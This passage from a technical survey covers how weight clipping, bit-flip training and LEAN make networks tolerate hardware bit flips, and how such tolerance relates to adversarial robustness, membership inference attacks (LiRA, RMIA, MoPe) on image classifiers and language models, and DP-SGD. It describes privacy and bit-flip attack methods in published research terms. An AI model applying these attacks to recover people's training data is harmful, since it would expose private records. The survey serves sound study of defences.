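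Clipping works because training pushes the network towards confident predictions, and with smaller weights it needs more neurons to make them. To give the right class a probability of 97% when there are ten classes, the network must score it about 5.7 higher than the others. If activations in the last hidden layer are at most 1 and weights can range from −1 to 1, each neuron can add up to 2 to the difference between two scores (1 to one score and −1 to the other), so three neurons are enough. If clipping limits the weights to between −0.1 and 0.1, each neuron can add only 0.2, and the network needs at least 29. Losing one neuron then reduces the lead by at most 0.2, compared with up to 2 without clipping.

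Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with *label smoothing*, which trains the network to give the right class a probability of only 90%. A lead of 4.4 is enough for that, so training puts less pressure on the network to use many weights. With 1% of the bits flipped, clipping alone had reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 32.05% to 13.08%. Adding label smoothing raised it to 29.40%, which removed most of the benefit. The test is not conclusive, because a smaller lead is also easier to overturn, however many weights produce it. But after clipping, fewer weights were zero and more were close to the limit, which supports the explanation.

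Clipping too tightly lowers accuracy. With a limit of 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and its error without faults rose to 7.10%.

The second method is to train on random bit errors. Each step makes two passes through the network, one with its stored weights intact and one after flipping each bit with probability $p$. The training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_w \; E\big[\ell(F_{\tilde w}(x),y) + \ell(F_w(x),y)\big]$$

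Here $\tilde w$ stands for the damaged weights. Different bits flip at each step, so the network cannot learn to avoid particular faulty cells. Flipping bits from the start can prevent the network from learning, so Stutz and colleagues begin flipping them only after the loss has fallen below a set level.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the 8-bit networks misclassified. Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own limit, because some layers have much larger weights than others.

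| Training | No faults | 1% of bits flipped | 1.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.32 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Clipping | 4.82 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Clipping and random bit errors | 4.90 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| Per-layer clipping | 4.96 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| Per-layer clipping and random bit errors | 4.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement, and training on bit errors matters more at high fault rates. Stutz and colleagues estimate that an 8-bit network can reduce the memory's energy use by about 20% while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

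### Chosen bit flips

To prepare a network for an attacker, Stutz and colleagues replace the random flips with the most harmful ones that their search, described in the section on measurement, can find. The objective has the same form as adversarial training:

$$\min_w \; E\Big[\max_{\tilde w}\; \ell(F_{\tilde w}(x),y)\Big]$$

During this training, the loss on the damaged network can be ten or a hundred times the normal loss, so Stutz and colleagues have to limit the size of the gradients. The results also depend heavily on the settings of the attack.

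When an attacker chose up to 320 bits to flip, an unprotected network's error rose above 90%, no better than guessing. Training on such flips reduced the error to 26.22%. Networks trained only with clipping or on random errors also did surprisingly well, though not as well. This may be because their computation is spread over many weights, which leaves fewer critical ones for an attacker to target.

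Even so, chosen flips remain far more dangerous than random ones. The network has 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits. Flipping a random 1% of these bits, about 440,000, left the best network in the table with an error of only 6.36%.

Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, a paper from October 2026, try to leave the attacker with fewer good targets. They estimate the damage from flipping the sign bit of weight $i$ as

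$$d_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right|\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the flip moves the weight, which in their 8-bit format is roughly the size of the layer's largest weight. LEAN adds two penalties to the loss. One pulls in each layer's largest 1% of weights, which reduces $\Delta$. The other reduces the gradients of the 1% of weights with the highest estimated damage.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten epochs of this training reduced the share of highly sensitive weights from 1% to 0.11%, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. Rahaman and Bhunia then flipped real bits to check the estimates. Flipping one of the 100 worst weights they found raised the loss by an average of 0.031 before the training and 0.009 after it. With only the penalty on large weights, the average rise was 0.012.

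Small gradients can make a network look safer than it is. At a high setting, the gradient penalty alone reduced the share of seemingly highly sensitive weights to 0.35%, but real flips did as much damage as before. A plain penalty on the squared length of the whole gradient, which resembles what SAM reduces, lowered the damage only to 0.026. Small gradients can also be misleading in attacks on inputs, as Galloway and colleagues found when the gradients in one of their networks vanished.

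LEAN alone does not stop a determined attacker. Without an error-correcting code, every network that Rahaman and Bhunia tested fell close to chance accuracy within 50 to 100 chosen bit flips. LEAN helped when they also protected the most sensitive 1% of the weights with such a code. The normally trained network then failed by 200 flips, while the LEAN network was still about 94% accurate after 300 flips in all three training runs, and after 500 in two of them. A Hessian-aware network with the same protection also failed by 200 flips, but Rahaman and Bhunia had trained it on their own ten-epoch schedule instead of the original one. They also assumed, without simulating the code, that it corrects every flip in the bits it covers.

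These results seem to conflict with those of Stutz and colleagues, whose network had an error of 26.22% under 320 flips without any code. But the two papers used different networks and attacks, and Rahaman and Bhunia did not include training on chosen flips among the four published defences they compared, so it is unclear which method would do better under the same attack.

LEAN also helped against random faults. When 6% of the bits were flipped in the weights that the code did not cover, the normal network lost seven points of accuracy with 20% of its weights covered, while a LEAN network lost one point with only 5.3% covered. This comparison rests on single runs at one fault rate.

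### How much harder is it to learn under chosen faults?

*A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* approaches the difference between random and chosen faults by asking how many training examples a learner needs. The aim is to find a network whose error under faults is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any network in a given class could achieve, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For random faults, the number of examples is at most of the order of

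$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. A learner needs this many examples even without faults, so random faults do not make learning harder in this sense. A randomly damaged network gives, on average, a blend of the answers of other networks in the same class, and blending does not make the class any richer.

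For chosen faults, the requirement can grow in proportion to the number of ways each network can break. The proof uses an artificial example in which each network outputs "yes" for a single number and "no" for all others. The possible numbers run from 1 to 300, but only 200 of them ever occur, and the right answer is always "no". A fault can make a network output "yes" for any number on its own list of 100. The ideal network's list contains the 100 numbers that never occur.

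After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 of the 200 numbers that occur, and it can't tell the rest from the numbers that never occur. Whichever list it picks, on average about half of the list will be numbers that do occur. An attacker can then cause errors on about 50 of the 200 real inputs, or a quarter of them. With longer lists, the learner needs proportionally more examples to do better.

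Deleted weights are much easier for a learner to handle because, in a single neuron, setting a weight to zero has the same effect as setting the input it multiplies to zero. The proof uses this to turn deleted weights into altered inputs, layer by layer. For networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, this gives the polynomial limit mentioned in the first section.

The guarantees compare a network with the best one available, so they don't ensure that the best one performs well. They also don't cover every adversarial example. The paper shows that an altered input can count as a fault, because it changes the function the network effectively computes. But the main theorems apply only if some setting of the weights could produce the changed function, and there may not be one.

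### Why tolerance might carry over to inputs

The link between weights and inputs is closest in a classifier with a single straight boundary. Suppose a correctly classified input $x$ lies at a distance $m$ from the boundary, and the weights have length $\lVert w\rVert$. The score in favour of the right class is then $\lVert w\rVert m$. An attacker who moves the input by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce it to

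$$\lVert w\rVert\,(m-\varepsilon)$$

An attacker who instead changes the weights by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of their length can reduce it to

$$\lVert w\rVert\,(m-\gamma\lVert x\rVert)$$

The two attacks do the same harm when $\varepsilon = \gamma\lVert x\rVert$. For an input of length 2, a 10% change in the weights does as much harm as moving the input by 0.2. Training this classifier to withstand the worst *relative* weight changes is therefore a form of adversarial training.

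The equivalence fails in three ways that matter in practice.

First, the weight changes may have a fixed absolute size $\rho$. The score then falls to $\lVert w\rVert m-\rho\lVert x\rVert$, and training can offset this drop by making the weights larger, without moving the boundary further from the inputs.

Random faults also test a classifier much less severely than an attacker does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A random change to them typically moves the score about 1/55 as much as an adversarial change of the same length (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072), because most of the random change runs parallel to the decision boundary. A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still have adversarial examples close to its inputs.

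The last difference is depth, since only the first layer of a deep network acts directly on the input. Training can make the later layers more tolerant of weight faults, for example by splitting neurons as in the second section, without changing the network's answers or its adversarial examples.

### Does it carry over in experiments?

Stutz and colleagues also flipped bits in the input images and in the activations. These are random faults rather than adversarial examples, but they show how far tolerance of faults in one place extends to faults in another. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10, in percent, for networks that all used per-layer clipping.

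| Faults during training | No faults | 1% of weight bits | 0.5% of input bits | 0.5% of activation bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96 | 7.04 | 22.80 | 21.58 |
| None, with tighter clipping | 5.62 | 6.65 | 26.50 | 27.36 |
| Weights | 4.62 | 6.36 | 22.40 | 19.83 |
| Weights and inputs | 5.50 | 7.49 | 9.10 | 25.83 |
| Activations | 5.43 | 7.96 | 21.90 | 10.16 |
| Weights, inputs and activations | 9.16 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 13.51 |

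Training with weight faults lowered the network's error on faulty inputs by only 0.4 points, while adding input faults to the training lowered it by more than 13. Tighter clipping made the network more tolerant of faulty weights but less tolerant of faulty inputs and activations. Training for all three kinds of fault nearly doubled the error when there were no faults. If tolerance of weight faults gives so little protection against *random* input faults, it is unlikely to give much against adversarial examples.

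Tsai and colleagues tested adversarial inputs directly. Besides the standard and adversarially trained digit networks described in the previous section, they trained one to withstand weight changes. Its loss included two penalties based on their mathematical bound:

$$\ell' = \ell + \alpha\,\tau + \beta\,\zeta$$

Here $\zeta$ is the most that weight changes alone could shift the margin, and $\tau$ is the further shift that input changes could add. The network trained for weight changes resisted them well, but it withstood adversarial inputs only slightly better than the standard network did. That small gain may not come from its tolerance of weight changes, because Tsai and colleagues also penalized sensitivity to inputs when training it. They counted the two penalties equally and allowed for input changes of 0.01.

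Some evidence on flatness is more encouraging. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), Zhang, He and colleagues report that SAM alone improves adversarial robustness without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. They suggest using it instead of adversarial training when ordinary accuracy matters more than robustness. This does not contradict the results on faulty inputs, because SAM trains on the worst small changes to the weights, which the linear example suggests are closer to adversarial inputs than random bit flips are. It also does not show that networks that survive bit flips are robust to adversarial examples, since SAM did not improve tolerance of bit flips in the test by Pranto and colleagues.

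### Changing weights and inputs together

Weight changes seem more useful when the training also includes adversarial inputs. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang proposed to make adversarially trained networks overfit their training attacks less by training on the worst combination of altered images and altered weights:

$$\min_w \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_{adv}} \ell\big(F_{w+v}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

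Each training step first finds adversarial versions of the images, then looks for a small change $v$ to the weights that makes the network do even worse on them. It calculates the gradient with the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights. The limit on $v$ in each layer is a fraction of the size of that layer's weights, so training can't weaken the effect of $v$ just by making the weights larger.

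Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, cite this method as empirical evidence that changing weights during training can improve robustness to new adversarial inputs. They also point out that the method changes weights to make the network more robust to altered inputs, whereas their own training is meant to make it tolerate changes in the weights themselves.

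Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much changing the weights of many adversarially trained networks raised their loss on adversarial images. Networks with a flatter loss, meaning one that rose less, tended to be more robust on new images. This correlation does not prove that flatness caused the robustness, but it fits the results of training with altered weights.

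In the earlier paper by Tsai and colleagues, adding the penalty $\zeta$ to adversarial training gave a 24% gain under joint attacks, which also favours a combination. The resulting network beat one trained with both penalties but without adversarial images, so a penalty based on the bound did not replace the images.

The size of the gain is less certain. Both networks that combined adversarial images with the weight penalty were trained against smaller image changes (0.08 and 0.03 per pixel) than those used in plain adversarial training (0.09), which could account for some of the improvement under weight changes. The score also averages accuracy over a chosen range of input and weight changes, so a different range could change the ranking.

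Adversarial training alone therefore seems to make networks less tolerant of weight faults, while training for weight faults alone has little effect on adversarial robustness. One plausible reason is that adversarial training has to change the function a network computes, and the new function may depend on fewer weights or leave smaller margins. Training for fault tolerance can often succeed by spreading the same function over more weights, which leaves its adversarial examples unchanged.

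Adding weight changes to adversarial training might repair some of the damage to fault tolerance, but a flat loss on adversarial images is not enough to show this. The proof by Yamada and colleagues illustrates that the loss can be sharp on adversarial images while being flat on unaltered ones. A better test would be to flip random and deliberately chosen bits in networks trained with and without the method of Wu and colleagues, then compare how much accuracy the networks lose on unaltered images.

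## Does tolerance of small changes make membership inference easier?

Tolerance of small changes often makes membership inference easier in image classifiers. Networks trained to tolerate small changes to their weights leak slightly more about their training data than ordinary networks do, and networks trained to tolerate small changes to their inputs can leak far more. But this evidence comes from flat and adversarially robust networks that nobody had tested with hardware faults. The size of the leak also depends on the attack, which can range from a one-line rule to a procedure that trains hundreds of extra networks.

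### Guessing from the loss

The simplest attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the network classifies it correctly. This attacker's true-positive rate is the network's training accuracy, and its false-positive rate is the network's test accuracy. The membership advantage, which is the difference between these rates, therefore equals the generalization gap. The plainly trained CIFAR-10 network of Duddu and colleagues had a gap of 9.26 points, so with equal numbers of members and non-members this attacker would be right 54.6% of the time.

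Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version in 2018. Suppose the loss $\ell$ on any record lies between 0 and $B$, and the attacker guesses "member" with probability $1-\ell/B$. The advantage is then

$$\frac{E_{\text{test}}[\ell]-E_{\text{train}}[\ell]}{B}$$

which is the gap in average loss, divided by the largest possible loss. The result assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution, and that the attacker knows $B$. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the formula reduces to the simple rule above.

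In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) describe the result as an upper limit on a threshold attack's advantage under certain assumptions. Other attacks can have an advantage larger than the gap between training and test accuracy. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a gap of only 5 points, and achieved an advantage of almost 15 points using a rule based on the network's confidence. The network classified most new images correctly, but with less confidence than its training images.

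This also shows a problem with using the gap as a substitute for fault tolerance. The gap would then measure both fault tolerance and resistance to the simplest membership attack, so the two could never conflict.

A confidence attack flags a record as training data if the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a *shadow model*, a network that imitates the target, on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow model trained on, they can find the threshold that best separates those records from the rest.

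Other attacks use the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is low when one class gets most of the probability. Plain entropy does not depend on whether the answer is right. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 99% and "cat" 1%, the entropy is 0.056 whether the picture shows a dog or a cat. The modified entropy of Song and Mittal also uses the true label. It is about 0.0002 if the picture shows a dog and 9.1 if it shows a cat, so a confident mistake no longer counts as a sign of membership.

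### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold works poorly because some records are easier to classify than others. A network may classify a clear photograph of a cat with high confidence even if the photograph was not in its training set, and classify an odd one that was in the set with only fair confidence. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) therefore estimates what score would be normal for each record.

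The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without it, and notes the score $s$ that each gives the record. The score can be any number that rises with the model's confidence in the right label. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the rest, and compares how well each curve explains the target network's score:

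$$\Lambda = \log\frac{\phi(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\phi(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Suppose an odd photograph scores 4 on average in models that trained on it and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model gives it 3.5, that score is about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set. A clear photograph might average 8.2 in models that trained on it and 8.0 in the others, with the same standard deviations. A score of 8.1 is equally likely in both groups, so it is no evidence of membership, even though the network is far more confident about this photograph.

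LiRA requires training many models. An "offline" version needs less computation because the attacker trains only models without the record, then checks whether the target's score would be unusual among theirs. Another attack, RMIA, compares the record with many others from the same population and needs far fewer extra models. Even so, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the need to retrain models remains the main obstacle to using such attacks for routine privacy checks.

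*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier tests overstated LiRA's power. Proper measures against overfitting during training remove much of its advantage without reducing the model's accuracy. The share of flagged records that are members also drops substantially if the attacker must set the threshold using shadow models and members are rare. LiRA's scores remain useful for ranking records by risk.

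### Flat networks leak more

Kim and colleagues compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the loss at the worst nearby weights. They randomly split each dataset in half 256 times and trained a network on one half of each split, so every record was a member for some networks and a non-member for others. One network served as the target and the rest as shadow models. They used two image datasets, as well as Purchase-100, which records customers' purchases, and Texas-100, which records hospital stays.

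| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy (%) | LiRA's AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.3 | 0.730 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 93.1 | 0.764 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 67.7 | 0.926 | 27.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 69.1 | 0.937 | 31.0 |
| Purchase-100 | ordinary | 76.5 | 0.689 | 1.4 |
| Purchase-100 | SAM | 77.4 | 0.702 | 1.6 |
| Texas-100 | ordinary | 46.9 | 0.808 | 6.9 |
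| Texas-100 | SAM | 49.2 | 0.816 | 8.2 |

SAM gave better test accuracy and more leakage than ordinary training on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could confidently identify about 40% more members after SAM. The difference on Purchase-100 is small enough to be noise, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to only about 20 non-members. RMIA and simple threshold attacks gave the same ranking in nearly every comparison. On EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs, an attack using a confidence threshold was right 77.07% of the time with SAM and 73.40% without it.

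Kim and colleagues also trained networks to be deliberately sharp, by rewarding a high loss at nearby weights. On CIFAR-100, the trace of the Hessian, which measures sharpness, was 1,557 for such a network, 308 for an ordinary one and 84 for one trained with SAM. The confidence attack was more accurate on the flatter networks, at 59.69% for the sharp network, 77.19% for the ordinary one and 79.10% for the SAM one. This is weaker evidence that flatness matters than it looks, because the sharp network may simply have fitted its training images less closely. Its test accuracy was about four points lower than the ordinary network's, and a network that fits its training data poorly leaks less information about it.

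The experiments included no hardware faults, so they concern flatness rather than fault tolerance. Making a network more fault tolerant does not necessarily leak more information to an attacker who sees only its outputs, because splitting neurons improves tolerance without changing those outputs.

### Memorization and steadier outputs

How can a network generalize better and still leak more? Part of the answer is that SAM helps the network learn rare kinds of example. A record's *memorization score* measures how much the network's answer on that record depends on having trained on it:

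$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with } i}\big[F(x_i)=y_i\big] - P_{\text{without } i}\big[F(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 90% of the networks trained with a picture of a white tiger recognize it, but only 20% of those trained on the same data without it do, its score is 0.7. A picture of an ordinary yellow tiger would score close to zero, because networks can learn to recognize it from the other tiger pictures.

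On CIFAR-100, SAM left fewer images with scores near zero and raised many into the middle of the range. The tiger images it memorized more strongly included unusual but correctly labelled ones, such as close-ups of heads, tigers in water and pictures of several tigers. Such images can help the network recognize similar ones. Kim and colleagues grouped the test images by how heavily each depended on a few training images, and found that SAM's gain in accuracy came mostly from the most dependent group. Ordinary training was very slightly better on typical images.

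Kim and colleagues took the scores for ordinary training from an earlier public release instead of calculating them the same way as their own, so other differences in training could explain part of the change.

The other reason is that a network trained with SAM gives fewer extremely confident answers on records it has not seen. An ordinary network sometimes gives such an answer, right or wrong, and the attacker mistakes the record for a member. With fewer of these mistakes, the attacker can tell members from non-members more easily.

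Kim and colleagues prove that this happens in a linear model with more weights than training records, which fits every record exactly. A small example illustrates the proof. A model has two weights, and its only training record has inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this record, and ordinary training from a start at zero finds the smallest such pair, (1, 1). Suppose that the inputs of other records follow bell curves around zero, with a variance of 4 for the first input and 1 for the second. The model's output on a new record then has a variance of

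$$4w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 5$$

With squared loss, the curvature for each weight grows with the variance of its input, so a penalty on sharpness moves weight from the first input to the second. If the model minimizes $w_1^2+w_2^2$ plus the sharpness term $4w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weights become about 0.57 and 1.43. The output on the training record is still 2, but the variance on new records falls to about 3.35. An attacker who flags every output of size 2 or more catches the training record with or without the penalty, but the penalty reduces the share of new records wrongly flagged from 37% to 27%.

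The theorem models SAM as a small sharpness penalty, so it is only a guide to what happens in deep networks. Still, Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained networks. The best confidence threshold was typically high, around 0.92, and more non-members exceeded it with ordinary training than with SAM.

### Robust networks leak much more

Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples. Three train the network on altered images, including TRADES, the method Duddu and colleagues used. The other three, called *verifiable* defences, calculate an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change could cause and train the network to lower that limit. To infer membership, the attacker set a threshold on the network's confidence in the original image, in an adversarial version of it, or in the calculated worst case.

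The table compares the membership advantage against the ordinary network with the advantage against the robust network that leaks the most. Yale Face contains portraits of 38 people under different lighting.

| Dataset | Ordinary network (points) | Leakiest robust network (points) | Ratio | Test accuracy, ordinary and robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.70 | 52.10 | 4.5 | 98.25 and 85.80 |
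| Fashion-MNIST | 14.24 | 28.98 | 2.0 | 92.18 and 90.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.86 | 51.34 | 3.5 | 95.01 and 87.25 |

All six defences increased the leak on Yale Face. On CIFAR-10, TRADES raised the advantage to 34 points, though at least one other defence did worse. Beyond images, adversarial training roughly doubled the advantage, from 10.72 to 20.26 points, for a network that recognizes activities such as walking or sitting from a phone's motion sensors.

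This happens because robust training can enforce stability only around the training examples. The network learns to keep its answer steady when an attacker alters one of those images, but this steadiness carries over poorly to new images. In Song and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a larger training bound made the network's behavior differ more between training and test images.

| Training bound | Accuracy on attacked training images (%) | Accuracy on attacked test images (%) | Accuracy of the best membership attack (%) |
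|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.99 | 82.20 | 66.54 |
| 4/255 | 99.89 | 70.03 | 72.43 |
| 8/255 | 96.08 | 46.61 | 75.67 |

With the largest bound, the gap in accuracy on attacked images is 49.5 points. An attacker could therefore alter each image, guess "member" whenever the network still answers correctly, and get an advantage of the same size, which is almost as good as the best threshold on confidence. The simplest attack achieves little against an ordinary network but becomes powerful when applied to altered images.

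Song and colleagues also measured directly how much the networks depended on individual images. They removed ten training images, one from each class, retrained the network, and checked how its confidence in the missing images changed. They did this six times, covering 60 images, and the changes were larger for the robust network. Using half of the training images instead of all of them for the robust part of the training reduced attack accuracy from 76% to about 67%.

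Robust training can make membership inference easier only if the network fits its training data well. On Fashion-MNIST, the three verifiable defences produced networks that leaked less than the ordinary one, with attack accuracies below 53% compared with 57%, but these networks classified less than 90% of their training images correctly. When Song and colleagues applied one of these defences to only a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a network can fit more easily, attack accuracy rose from 71.50% to as much as 78.50%, then fell at larger perturbation bounds as the fit got worse.

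The conflict may be avoidable. Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network's responses to altered images, taken as a group, similar to its responses to the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy on altered test images from 68.06% to 78.65% and cut the accuracy of membership inference from 64.49% to 51.49%, below the figure for ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about four points. On Yale Face, the penalty helped less, and the network still leaked more than twice as much as the ordinary one.

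These figures are averages over all records, and Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the records they were testing, which makes the attacks look slightly stronger than they are. Their study also came before LiRA, and it doesn't measure how many people an attacker could identify with only 0.1% false positives. The difference could be larger or smaller in a LiRA test of the same networks, because LiRA would also be stronger against the ordinary network.

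### Tolerance as a clue

When members tolerate changes better than non-members, an attacker can use that difference to tell them apart. Against an adversarially trained Yale Face network, a threshold on confidence in the original images was right 61.69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.83% when the attacker altered each image first and used the network's confidence in the altered version. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, altering the images made the attack nearly useless, lowering its accuracy from 57.43% to 50.86%, because members and non-members were equally easy to disturb.

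The attacker doesn't need to know the exact training bound. For Yale Face networks trained with a bound of 8/255, the attack worked best with changes of 9/255 or 10/255.

Robust training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, so they often lie farther from it than new images do. Suppose a robust network classifies two portraits with the same confidence, but changing its answer takes an alteration of 3/255 for the first and 9/255 for the second. The second portrait is more likely to have been in the training set. An attacker could make this comparison even if the network revealed only its predicted class, by enlarging the alteration to each portrait until the class changes.

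Song and colleagues extracted still more information by altering each CIFAR-10 image nine times, each time towards a different wrong class, and training a small network to guess membership from the nine results. This attack was the most accurate of the five they compared for every class, with accuracies between 69% and 91%, though it usually beat the next best by no more than a few percentage points.

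Poor tolerance of small changes can also reveal membership. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes some attacks on language models that compare the loss on a text with the loss on slightly different versions of it. If the model has memorized the exact wording, changing a few words should make the loss jump. Unlike adversarial training of a classifier, ordinary training of a language model doesn't teach it to be stable around its training examples.

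Attackers with access to a model's weights can disturb those instead. An attack called MoPe adds random noise to the weights and measures how much the loss on a given text rises, which is in effect a measure of sharpness for that text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested it on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. On the smallest model, with 70 million weights, MoPe identified members at about 2.5 times the rate expected from guessing, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This advantage shrank on larger models.

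### Membership inference on language models

Membership attacks on large language models are much weaker than those on small image classifiers, mainly because a language model typically sees each text only once or a few times, among billions of others. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion weights and found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They also explained that some earlier attacks had seemed successful because researchers had often used newer texts as non-members, so the attacks could succeed by telling old texts from new ones.

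*CheckMIABench* avoids this problem by using a Pythia model that has almost finished its first pass through the data. Texts from before that point in training are the members, and texts from after it are the non-members. Both groups come from the same shuffled collection. None of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale to test whether the earlier attacks failed because they were weak or because the models revealed nothing about membership. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 of them as reference models for each attack. When the models made one pass through an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The model with 1 billion weights was near the bottom, at 0.553. The models therefore do reveal some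 membership information, but even an attacker with enormous computing power can detect little of it.

Training on the same data repeatedly makes membership inference easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For a larger model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. A text that can be identified as a member may still be hard to extract from the model. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest in one model, 713 were members, but extracting even the easiest of these with 90% probability would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

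In the cleanest experiment so far, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, October 2026) repeated the second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which they were used. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, picked one document from each pair at random, and put it into the training data in place of some of the original text. The official model had been trained on the same texts in the same order except for those replacements, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

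For documents that the model had seen exactly once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767. With a single threshold for all kinds of document, this attack caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined version caught 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each kind of document. No real attacker would have this reference model, but a model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as useful. Attacks without any reference model performed close to chance.

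Membership inference is difficult partly because training on one document also changes the model's predictions for others. Scientific papers outside the new model's training data became more probable because the model had been trained on similar papers. This change was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper, so an attacker who only checks whether a text has become more probable will mistake many non-members for members.

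Evidence of membership grows quickly with more copies of a document or more documents. For scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues could identify most members at a 1% false positive rate once the model had seen each paper somewhere between four and eight times. When they tested whether the model had trained on a whole collection, 13 matched pairs of documents were enough to detect it 80% of the time. A publisher with thousands of articles might therefore be able to show that a model had trained on them, even though the author of a single article could not.

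## Does differential privacy make a network more tolerant of faults?

Differential privacy might make a network more tolerant of faults, but no published study appears to have tested this by damaging a privately trained network. Duddu and colleagues concluded that private training raises fault tolerance, but they judged their private networks only by the generalization gap. Other indirect evidence is mixed. The loss surface around a private network is sometimes flatter and sometimes sharper than around an ordinary one, and many private networks are easier to fool with adversarial examples. The effect of faults on privacy is clearer. Random faults after training can't weaken a privacy guarantee, but faults during training can destroy it.

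### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a network under differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a random batch of $B$ training examples.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ of the loss for each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit $C$ shrinks to length $C$, and the others stay as they are:

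$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/C)}$$

4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

5. Update the weights, using the learning rate $\eta$: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\tilde g$.

Clipping with $C = 1$ shortens the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, to (0.6, 0.8), and leaves (0.3, 0.4) unchanged because its length is only 0.5. The noise term $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$ contains a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$.

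As Bu and Zhang (2022) explain in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, and the noise hides the remaining change. Adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most $C$. With $\sigma = 1.3$, this change is at most 0.77 standard deviations of the noise, too little for an observer to tell reliably whether the record was there. Each step reveals a little more, and a calculation called privacy accounting combines the steps into the final $\varepsilon_{dp}$ and $\delta_{dp}$.

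The noise added in private training can be larger than the gradient itself. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used a noise multiplier of $\sigma = 1.3$, a clipping norm of $C = 1$ and batches of 256, so the noise in each weight's average gradient had a standard deviation of about 0.005. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 5, while the average clipped gradient can't be longer than 1. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at every step and largely cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction.

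### Gradient noise and weight noise

DP-SGD could plausibly improve fault tolerance because each update carries noise from the gradient into the weights, so every later step starts from slightly wrong weights. This resembles the older method of adding noise to the weights during training, which favours flat regions of the loss.

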